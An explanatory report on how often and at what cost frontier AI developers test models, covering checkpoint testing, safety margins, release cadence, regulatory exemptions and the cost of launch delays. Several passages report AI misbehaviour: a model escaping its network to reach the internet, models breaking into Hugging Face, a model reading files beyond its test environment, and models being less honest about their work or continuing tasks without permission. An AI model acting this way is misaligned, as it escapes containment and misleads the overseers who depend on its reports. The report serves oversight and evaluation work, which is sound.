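Early safety frameworks spaced tests by effective compute, which is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing as before, with methods twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold.

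In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which can make it much more capable with little computing. Anthropic and OpenAI also tied their early testing intervals to growth in effective compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days at a steady rate and ends with ten times the effective compute of its last tested model. The new model reaches the old one's level on day 10 and six times that level on day 60. A rule that requires a test at every sixfold increase then leads to one test during the run, with 40 days to finish it before training ends. A rule that requires a test at every doubling leads to tests on days 20, 40 and 80. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so even under this stricter rule, no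 new test is due in the last 20 days.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically provide for testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Newer documents from OpenAI and Anthropic set intervals by the calendar or by stages of development:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, from February 2026, provides for a report on overall risk every three to six months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary, describes the policy as a plan of action that the company can change at any time.
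- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and will revise them if post-training changes what a model can do.
- Under the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

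Outsiders can check a calendar deadline more easily than a compute interval, because only the developer knows its effective compute. But a fixed period such as six months gives less control over how much a model improves between tests, because the pace of improvement varies.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate each time a model reaches an agreed threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. OpenAI would base the threshold partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Calculating perplexity for every checkpoint takes little compute, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

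### The safety margin

A model keeps improving while testers work on a checkpoint, and then until they test the next one. Developers therefore need an alert level below the level they consider dangerous. The gap has to be at least as large as the growth possible before the next results arrive:

*alert level = danger level ÷ (growth before the next results × allowance for weak elicitation)*

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The length of task its models can complete doubles every 16 weeks, each round of testing takes two weeks, and better elicitation might let a model complete tasks 1.5 times as long.

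| Interval between tests | Time before the next results | Growth in that time | Alert level | Alert level with the elicitation allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.30 times | 31 hours | 21 hours |
| 12 weeks | 14 weeks | 1.83 times | 22 hours | 15 hours |

A developer can save money by testing less often, but it then needs a lower alert level, so it may have to add safeguards or stop training while the model is still far from dangerous. Testing every four weeks means 13 rounds a year instead of about four, but it lets the developer set a higher alert level.

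Google DeepMind's early framework recognised this and called for "early warning evaluations" with an adequate buffer. The company's researchers also tentatively proposed a trigger for self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread and sustain copies of itself. They thought a model that set off this trigger would probably be within a sixfold increase in effective compute of the dangerous level. That would be too late if tests were run only at every sixfold increase, because a model just below the trigger at one test could become dangerous before the next. A safe trigger would have to go off while the model was almost certainly more than a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level.

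### What testing effort buys

The margin only helps if the tests can detect the ability in question. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They put all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10, and in their example AI systems climb it by one point per time step. The effort that testers put into each level determines a detection rate, *r*. If this rate is constant, the chance that testers still haven't noticed that a system has crossed the danger threshold is

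*chance of a miss = e^(−r × x)*

where *x* is how far the system has climbed past the threshold. The table shows their results for strong testing (*r* = 2) and weak testing (*r* = 0.5). Both rates are worked out here from the results. The lag is the average number of time steps before testers notice, leaving out the cases where they never do.

| Range of danger covered well | Strong testing | Weak testing |
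|---|---|---|
| The whole scale, with the threshold at 5 | Almost no misses, lag 0.5 | Chance of a miss just under 0.1, lag 1.5 |
| Only up to 6, with the threshold at 5 | Chance of a miss about 0.1, lag just under 0.5 | Chance of a miss 0.4, lag 1.27 |
| Only up to 6, with the threshold above 6 | Chance of a miss over 0.8 | Chance of a miss over 0.8 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the last row matters for checkpoint testing because running a suite on more checkpoints won't help if none of its tasks are hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. A developer that can afford either a sixth round of an old suite or a few harder tasks should probably choose the harder tasks.

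Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests for dangers near the current level and tests for more severe ones. A developer that tests only for the more severe dangers may not see how fast its models are approaching them. They also find that a developer that starts building tests late has to spend more in less time to get even a moderate chance of detecting danger, with less information about which tests to focus on.

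Their model can't determine how many checkpoints a developer should test, because they found it hard to derive detection rates from real evaluations. It also assumes that tests never give false alarms.

### Early versions in practice

OpenAI gave outside red-teamers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work, according to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. METR and other outside testers have also tested early versions of several later models.

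Testing an early version of a model is useful even if its score is out of date by launch, because the test can reveal faulty tasks, as it did when METR tested an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Finding these faults during training leaves more of the final week for measuring the model.

In November 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of access when it signed agreements with four outside organisations. Their assessors can get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms:

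- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
- METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027.
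- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

At the salaries METR advertises, Apollo's team would cost about $500,000 to $900,000 for the four months. These assessors have far more time than the days or weeks outside testers usually get before a launch. But they are studying alignment and safeguards, so OpenAI still needs separate tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

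The access is also narrower than the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. The restrictions matter for checkpoint testing because a score doesn't show what the developer changed between two versions, but the staff who made the changes could explain them.

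### When the launched model is a different one

Checkpoint testing relies on the assumption that earlier results remain valid as systems advance, which Bova and colleagues also make in their model. If that is true, testers need to check only what the newest version might have gained. The assumption was in dispute in 2025, when a former OpenAI employee objected to testing checkpoints and the company replied that they were nearly identical to the final models.

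OpenAI's reply is more convincing for tests of knowledge than for tests of skill at long tasks. Knowledge changes relatively little late in training. GPT-4's raw model did about as well on multiple-choice exams as the finished one, so a test of biological knowledge on a late checkpoint should give a fair idea of the final result. Skill at long tasks is harder to forecast, because a developer may add much of it through reinforcement learning near the end.

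Behaviour can get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch after internal testing. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

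The case shows that good results from an earlier version don't guarantee good behaviour in a later one. But OpenAI compared two successive models, so it doesn't prove that a checkpoint of GPT-6.1 Astra would have given a misleading result. OpenAI hopes to build future models by running more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If that works, differences between those models will come from the later training, and alignment tests on the base model would be a poor guide to how they behave.

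It makes sense for developers to test knowledge and long tasks early and rerun a sample of those tests at the end, but to repeat alignment and safeguard tests in full on the release candidate. A developer that changes the model after those last two sets of tests should repeat them. In the timeline above, such a late change would add at least another week.

### The extra computing

Testing checkpoints can become expensive when there are many of them, as with Pythia, a family of small open models. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of Pythia's 16 models so that others could study how models develop during training. That makes 2,464 checkpoints, as Hugging Face notes in its article on evaluation costs. The article also cites a warning by Perlitz and colleagues that testing checkpoints can cost even more than pretraining.

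This is a real risk for small models, which are cheap to train. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million, and a developer would normally test only a handful of checkpoints. The table shows the cost of testing five checkpoints, and 154 for comparison, at the API prices from the section on computing costs.

| Test | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints | 154 checkpoints |
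|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, one pass at o1's prices | $9,680 | $48,400 | $1.5 million |
| AISI's 71 hacking tasks, at 85 cents per million tokens | $15,000 | $75,000 | $2.3 million |
| The same tasks at Mythos Preview's undiscounted input price | $444,000 | $2.2 million | $68 million |

Even the most expensive five-checkpoint plan would cost less than 5% as much as a $50 million training run. Testing all 154 checkpoints at the same price per checkpoint could cost more than the training. Weak checkpoints aren't necessarily cheaper to test than strong ones, since a test ends when the model succeeds, and a model that keeps failing uses its whole token budget.

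Monitoring the model during training and testing adds to the cost. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations of its stronger models. One part checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely. At 20%, monitoring $2.2 million of checkpoint testing would add about $440,000.

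### Harm before launch

Checkpoint testing first appealed to developers with a launch date because it saved time. A stronger reason emerged in 2026, when Marius Hobbhahn argued that a model can do damage before release. Axios quoted him in July as saying, "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already."

OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test that same month. In a second incident, on 20 September, a model at OpenAI used a gap in the network settings to get limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on the company's own disclosure. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The second incident supports his argument even better, because the model was still in training and no test in the weeks before launch could have prevented it.

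Testing more checkpoints for hacking ability also creates more chances for an escape like the one in July, so a developer needs secure environments from the first test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards as soon as a model in development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whatever the plans for release. A developer can apply such a rule in time only if it tests during training. OpenAI went further during the August delay to its largest training run, when it did smaller runs and tests first to see how the models behaved.

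On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which nuclear power and aviation already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to the decision to keep training. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

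Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure, in which the training team writes the case, a colleague writes a report on any weaknesses they find in it, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends using checkpoints to test containment by attacking its own research environment, so that it can find gaps before a stronger version does.

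These reviews can use up the time that early testing saves. If training stops for four days at each of three reviews, the release candidate arrives 12 days later, a delay about as long as the one or two weeks of final testing in the timeline. Training could continue during the reviews, but the safety margin would then have to cover any capabilities the model gained in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

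The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so OpenAI would still need to test a model before staff use it and again before public release. OpenAI could reuse much of the evidence from training if the later versions have not changed too much.

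## New versions every few weeks: the recurring cost of retesting

A developer pays to run its tests again for every model it releases, and releases now come only weeks apart. The dates of OpenAI's main releases up to GPT-5.5 come from Epoch AI's table of models. The last two dates are the public launch of GPT-5.6 and the start of GPT-6 Astra's rollout.

| Model | Date | Days since the previous release |
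|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The average gap is 53 days. The list leaves out smaller variants, such as the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released 12 days after the main model. Anthropic released at least seven models between 5 February and 1 September 2026, and two of the gaps between them were 12 days.

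Epoch also tracks how long each model leads its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Since then 17 models have led, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, so some of these leads ended on differences too small to matter.

### Why a six-month test no longer fits

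If OpenAI had started a six-month test of GPT-5.2 on the day it released the model, the results would have arrived in June 2026, after the releases of GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At this pace of about one release every 53 days, a company that tested every model for six months would have three or four models under test at any time (182 ÷ 53 = 3.4).

A company could hire enough teams to test every new version, but each model would still launch months late unless most of the testing ran during training. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A closed model held back for six months could therefore launch after an open-weight model had matched it.

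Some shorter tests don't fit between releases either. The laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks, or 56 days, which is at least as long as four of the five gaps in the table. The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an example, which is 28 calendar days, the same as the gap between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4.

### A year with two releases and a year with eight

The yearly bill combines the fixed and running costs:

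*yearly cost = fixed cost + releases × running cost per model*

The amounts below are midpoints of the ranges calculated in earlier sections, and the staff cost assumes a salary of $350,000, the middle of METR's advertised range.

| Item | Type of cost | Assumed amount |
|---|---|---|
| One new suite of 50 long tasks | Fixed, once a year | $1.55 million |
| One laboratory trial with novices | Fixed, once a year | $2 million |
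| 71 hacking tasks, five attempts each | Running, per model | $230,000 |
| Fees for 50 expert red-teamers | Running, per model | $125,000 |
| A written-planning trial | Running, per model | $30,000 |
| Staff support for one outside evaluator | Running, per model | $80,000 |
| Five of the developer's own testers for eight weeks | Running, per model | $270,000 |

The fixed cost is $3.55 million a year and the running cost is $735,000 per model.

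| | Two releases | Eight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $3.55 million | $3.55 million |
| Running cost | $1.47 million | $5.88 million |
| Total for the year | $5.02 million | $9.43 million |
| Fixed cost per model | $1.78 million | $440,000 |
| Total cost per model | $2.51 million | $1.18 million |
| Weeks of testing | 16 | 64 |

Going from two releases a year to eight cuts the fixed cost per model by three quarters but nearly doubles the yearly total. The total rises from $2.4 million to $4.4 million at the low end of every range, and from $7.6 million to $14.4 million at the high end.

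The calculation assumes that models improve by the same amount over the year in both cases, so a test suite lasts about as long whether the improvement comes in two large steps or eight small ones.

The problem in the last row of the table is harder to solve with money. One team can't do 64 weeks of testing in a year, so the developer needs a second team or has to test less. A light check, with the hacking tasks at the lower price and one week of the team's time, costs about $50,000. If six of the eight releases are small updates that need only this check, the yearly total falls to $5.3 million and the testing to 22 weeks, close to the figures for two releases. Developers therefore have good reason to want some updates to count as small.

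### How developers and laws define a small update

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company's broadest assessments, its Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than with each release. Between reports, the policy requires a separate public risk analysis of a newly released model only if Anthropic considers it "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

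Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains which tests the company may skip. For a model that doesn't push the frontier, the company may leave out the most laborious work, such as uplift trials, because the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if it already has the safeguards for that level in place. This is a sensible way to save effort only as long as those safeguards hold, because then the answer would not change what the company does.

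Like OpenAI's governance framework, the European Commission's Code of Practice can trigger a new assessment after further post-training. The Code's trigger applies if the training materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. Giving the model more tools or a larger computing budget for each task can also count. When a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market, though it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

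The Code also has a rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer first picks a "safe reference model". This model must have passed a full risk assessment that the developer has reported to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know the reference well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It then compares the new model with the reference on three conditions, separately for each type of risk:

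1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

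The developer also has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. The benchmarks in the second condition can be very cheap. For example, one run of the Virology Capabilities Test would cost about $600 at the prices used earlier.

The Code's exemption from independent evaluation applies to each risk separately. If a model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for the developer's most capable models. The developer still has to do its own assessment before release, so the exemption saves more on outside testing and paperwork than on in-house tests.

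California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies.

### Claude Fable 5.1 under each rule

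Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, 84 days after Fable 5. Judging by the company's own benchmark results, this was more than a small update, despite the version number. TechSpot reported that scores rose from 42% to 55.8% on a test of command-line programming and from 24.7% to 52.6% on a test of scientific research.

Anthropic tested the model as an advance on its most capable earlier models. Biology and chemistry experts probed it, and METR assessed its ability to do AI research. Five biologists with doctorates worked with AI specialists in a 16-hour planning exercise. Reusing several tests from earlier models kept the fixed cost down, but Anthropic still had to pay people to take part in the exercises.

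Under the EU rule, the answer could differ from one risk to another if Anthropic used Fable 5 as the reference. Most of the results below come from Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, the versions with looser safeguards.

| Risk | Evidence in the system card | Would the update qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.58 on the virology test, against 0.59 before; biology experts who had tested both models rated the new one equal or lower | Arguably, though Anthropic also describes modest gains |
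| Cyberattacks | Equal or better results across Anthropic's own hacking tests; Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities | Probably not, because of the second and third conditions |
| Loss of control | Somewhat better at acting covertly than earlier models | Probably not, because of the third condition |

These judgments come from applying the Code's text, not from a ruling by the AI Office. They suggest that Anthropic could have skipped at most the independent tests for biological weapons.

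Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as configurations of a new model, so SB 53 required a report whether or not the changes were substantial.

The outside tests of this update were worthwhile. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, an incident Anthropic rated low severity. Anthropic also found that the model was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, which a comparison of capability scores would not have shown.

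Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, is a better candidate for lighter testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it is the most capable Sonnet so far but does not advance the company's overall frontier. The natural reference model is therefore a stronger one that Anthropic has already assessed, such as Fable 5, rather than the weaker Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 would still fail the third condition if its safeguards were materially weaker than the reference model's.

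### Small steps that add up

If a developer compares every update only with the one before, each step can be small enough for an exemption while the total grows large. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the leading models now replace each other faster but in smaller steps. OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 show how such steps accumulate on Epoch's index:

| Model | Release | Score | Error range | Change from the previous model |
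|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | 147.2 to 156.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | 151.2 to 160.3 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.8 to 164.1 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 163.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 156.4 to 165.9 | +2.4 |

Each model's error range overlaps with the previous model's, but GPT-5.5's range starts just above the top of GPT-5's. The steps add up to 8.6 points, slightly more than the average gap of 8 points that Epoch found between the best open-weight and closed models. The index measures general ability, so it doesn't show how much more dangerous GPT-5.5 is than GPT-5, if at all. But scores on dangerous capability evaluations could drift in the same way.

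Keeping the same reference model until the next full test prevents this. Suppose a developer skips full testing for any model that scores less than 4 points above the reference (a hypothetical limit). If the reference is always the previous model, all five updates are exempt. If the reference stays at GPT-5, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 5.9 points above it and gets a full test. GPT-5.3 Codex then becomes the reference, and the next two models are within the limit.

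At the running costs assumed above, the choice would make this difference over the five updates:

| Policy | Full tests | Light checks | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous model | 0 | 5 | $250,000 |
| Compare with the last fully tested model | 1 | 4 | $935,000 |
| Test every model in full | 5 | 0 | $3.7 million |

The fixed-reference policy costs about $700,000 more than the weakest policy, but it detects the accumulated change and costs a quarter as much as testing everything.

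The EU Code only partly closes this gap. An update that skips independent evaluation can still pass the developer's own full assessment, and then appears to qualify as the reference for the next update. Over several releases, a developer could move a long way from the last model that outsiders tested. The safety margin and the requirement that gains be minor limit this, but the developer applies both itself. A simple fix would be to accept only independently tested models as references for the exemption from independent evaluation.

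If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code gives the developer up to six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. At an average of 53 days between releases, three more models could come out in that time.

Anthropic's rule for extra analysis also has a moving baseline, because the company compares a new model with every model it has already analysed in public, including in system cards. The regular Risk Report limits how much growth can go unreviewed, since it covers all the company's public models at once. OpenAI's models gained 8.6 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, a report every three months would allow about 3 points of unreviewed growth, and one every six months would allow about 6.

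Periodic reports can leave a new model uncovered for months. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July, so it doesn't include Fable 5.1. The next report is due between November and February, two to five months after that model's release. Until then, the public has the analysis in the model's system card.

The Risk Reports also aren't necessarily independent. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits significant information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar.

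Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. A calendar rule can force a full test of a model that has barely changed, such as GPT-5.1, or leave a large jump in capability untested for months. A fixed reference responds to the size of the change but depends on benchmarks where scores can still rise. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. If a later model can only gain a few more hundredths, it may look "similarly safe" because the test has too few difficult questions. A developer can use the fixed reference to decide when to test early and the calendar to set the latest date for testing.

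### Missing and late system cards

A system card shows outsiders whether a developer tested an update or exempted it from testing. Several companies released models without one in 2025, for different reasons.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate card because the model wasn't at the frontier. Epoch AI's scores support that reason, giving GPT-4.1 137.5 points and o1, released four months earlier, 142.7. But GPT-4.1 is also about 8 points above the latest version of GPT-4o, so the size of the step depends on which model it is compared with. Without a card, readers could not see which comparison OpenAI had made for each risk, or whether GPT-4.1's safeguards were as strong as those of the model it was compared with.

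Google had a weaker reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its version of a system card. It released the model on 25 March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later, explaining in the meantime that the release was experimental. That label describes Google's plans for the product, but people could already use the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also at the frontier, and its release ended o1's 98 days in the lead on Epoch's index.

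xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card the following month. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. A safety adviser to xAI replied that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations, but it had not published the results. A missing card therefore doesn't prove that a developer skipped its tests. It does stop users and outside experts from checking the tests before the model is in wide use.

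The newer rules leave less room for such delays. SB 53 requires the report by the time of release. The European Commission's Code requires developers to give the AI Office a full report by then, but allows up to 15 more business days if the office receives an interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith. That is three weeks, about as long as Google took. Under the Code, the public gets a summary where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

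Writing the cards also takes time, and the one for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic had to correct its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after releasing the model, according to the card's changelog. Some figures referred to Mythos instead of Fable, and one result gave the wrong effort setting. For a small update, a developer could publish a much shorter card that names the reference model, lists what changed and gives the results of the repeated tests.

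## What a week of delay is worth, compared with the cost of testing

A developer that launches a model late loses some of the money the model would have earned. How much depends on what the company can sell in the meantime:

*cost of delay = weeks × extra weekly revenue from the new model + lasting loss of customers to rivals*

The extra revenue is what the new model would bring in beyond what the model already on sale brings in. "Weeks" means weeks of added delay, not the length of the tests.

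### A worked example

In May 2026 Anthropic stated a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $47 billion, or about $0.9 billion a week. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, provides a check. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, a news summary, gives second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, or $0.89 billion a week. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week.

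Assuming a new model adds 5% to revenue, a week of delay costs about $45 million at the May rate. Anthropic's growth suggests a rough upper limit for that percentage. Its revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, and if three new models had produced all of that growth in equal steps, each would have added about 13%. That is probably too high, because new customers and new uses of older models must have contributed.

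| Assumed extra revenue from the new model | One week at the May run rate | One week at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9 million | $13 million |
| 5% | $45 million | $65 million |
| 13% | $118 million | $168 million |

A week of delay costs Anthropic less in profit than in revenue, but more than its operating margin suggests. Operating income in the second quarter was $974 million, about 8% of revenue, and at that margin $45 million in sales yields less than $4 million in profit. But the research behind the model costs the same whether or not the model is on sale, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed too, while its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models. The lost profit approaches the full $45 million if chips rented for the launch stand idle, and is smaller if the company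 can use them to serve the old model or train the next one.

The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, includes a net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which took no cash out of the company, so the net loss is not useful for this comparison.

### Three hours of delay

For a company of Anthropic's size, a week of delay costs far more than the tests themselves. Running the tests on one model costs about $735,000, as estimated in the previous section. At $45 million a week, or about $269,000 an hour, that equals less than three hours of delay. The yearly bill for eight releases, including a new test suite and a laboratory trial, is $9.43 million, or 35 hours of delay. Even if a new model adds only 1% to revenue, the yearly bill equals about a week of delay.

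Testing is also cheap compared with training. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million. Testing costs a total of $1.18 million per model at eight releases a year, which is 1% to 2% of the training cost, and $2.51 million per model at two releases a year, which is 2.5% to 5%.

The newest training runs probably cost more. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, its largest run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the rate Hugging Face assumed for much smaller jobs, 100,000 GPUs would cost $3.6 million a day. If the run lasted 90 days, which is a guess, it would cost $324 million, and $1.18 million of testing would be less than 0.4% of that.

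These estimates of testing costs are based on public prices and could be much too low. They leave out the cost of developing safeguards, for instance. But Anthropic's operating costs were about $10.6 billion in the second quarter, so even a yearly testing bill ten times the estimate would be about 0.2% of a year's operating costs at that rate.

A large developer should therefore be willing to spend heavily to save time. Five extra testers for eight weeks cost about $270,000 and pay for themselves if they bring the launch forward by one hour. Most of the delay in testing comes from things money can't buy at short notice, such as a free week in a weapons expert's schedule or the 14 hours an agent needs for a single task. One exception is the limit on outside testers' connections, which the developer can raise at any time.

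### Smaller developers and open weights

For a small company the comparison comes out the other way. The annual revenue at which a delay costs as much as the tests is:

*break-even revenue = running cost of testing × 52 ÷ (share added by the new model × weeks of delay)*

If testing costs $735,000 and the release would raise revenue by 5%, a one-week delay costs as much as the testing for a developer with annual revenue of about $764 million. A developer with annual revenue of $50 million loses only $48,000 in a week, so the full set of tests costs 15 times as much as the delay. That developer would save money by having one small team run the tests in sequence, even if the launch slips. But if a start-up needs a launch to raise its next round of funding, a few weeks could matter more than the formula implies.

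Developers of open-weight models may earn nothing directly from a release, but a delay still loses them attention, users and perhaps sales of related services. They also need an extra test, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained it as an attacker might, once for biological and chemical weapons and once for hacking. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach the "High" danger level in either field. OpenAI also found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained version, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have done little to limit attackers.

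If someone discovers a danger after an open-weight release, the developer can't recall the copies. Waiting also costs less for these models. Both are reasons to test them for longer, but their developers often have less money for testing.

### Ways to make waiting cheaper

The formula already includes the first saving, because a company that keeps selling its old model loses only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in. Staged access reduces the loss further. If the customers who get the model first account for 60% of the extra revenue, delaying access for everyone else by a week costs $18 million instead of $45 million. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, so a first group of large customers could bring in a good part of a launch's revenue.

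A developer can also hold back one ability instead of the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to release GPT-6 Astra widely but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its safety checks could interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review a paused task and continue, but tasks run through the API would stop.

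Staff can use a model while testers are still working on it, so the developer gets some benefit before sales begin. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained for long tasks. The employees ran into new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. Internal use can therefore save money and improve testing, but only if the company can contain the model.

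A week saved may be worth more than the early sales it brings if the company relies on its models to build their successors. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that using models this way is the core of its business plan.

### Do customers leave when a launch slips?

Short leads make waiting more expensive. The median model has led Epoch AI's capability index for about seven weeks, so a four-week delay could use up more than half of the time in which customers would pay extra for the best available model. Customers also move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Most of that revenue is not extra, though, because many of those customers would otherwise have paid for an older Claude model.

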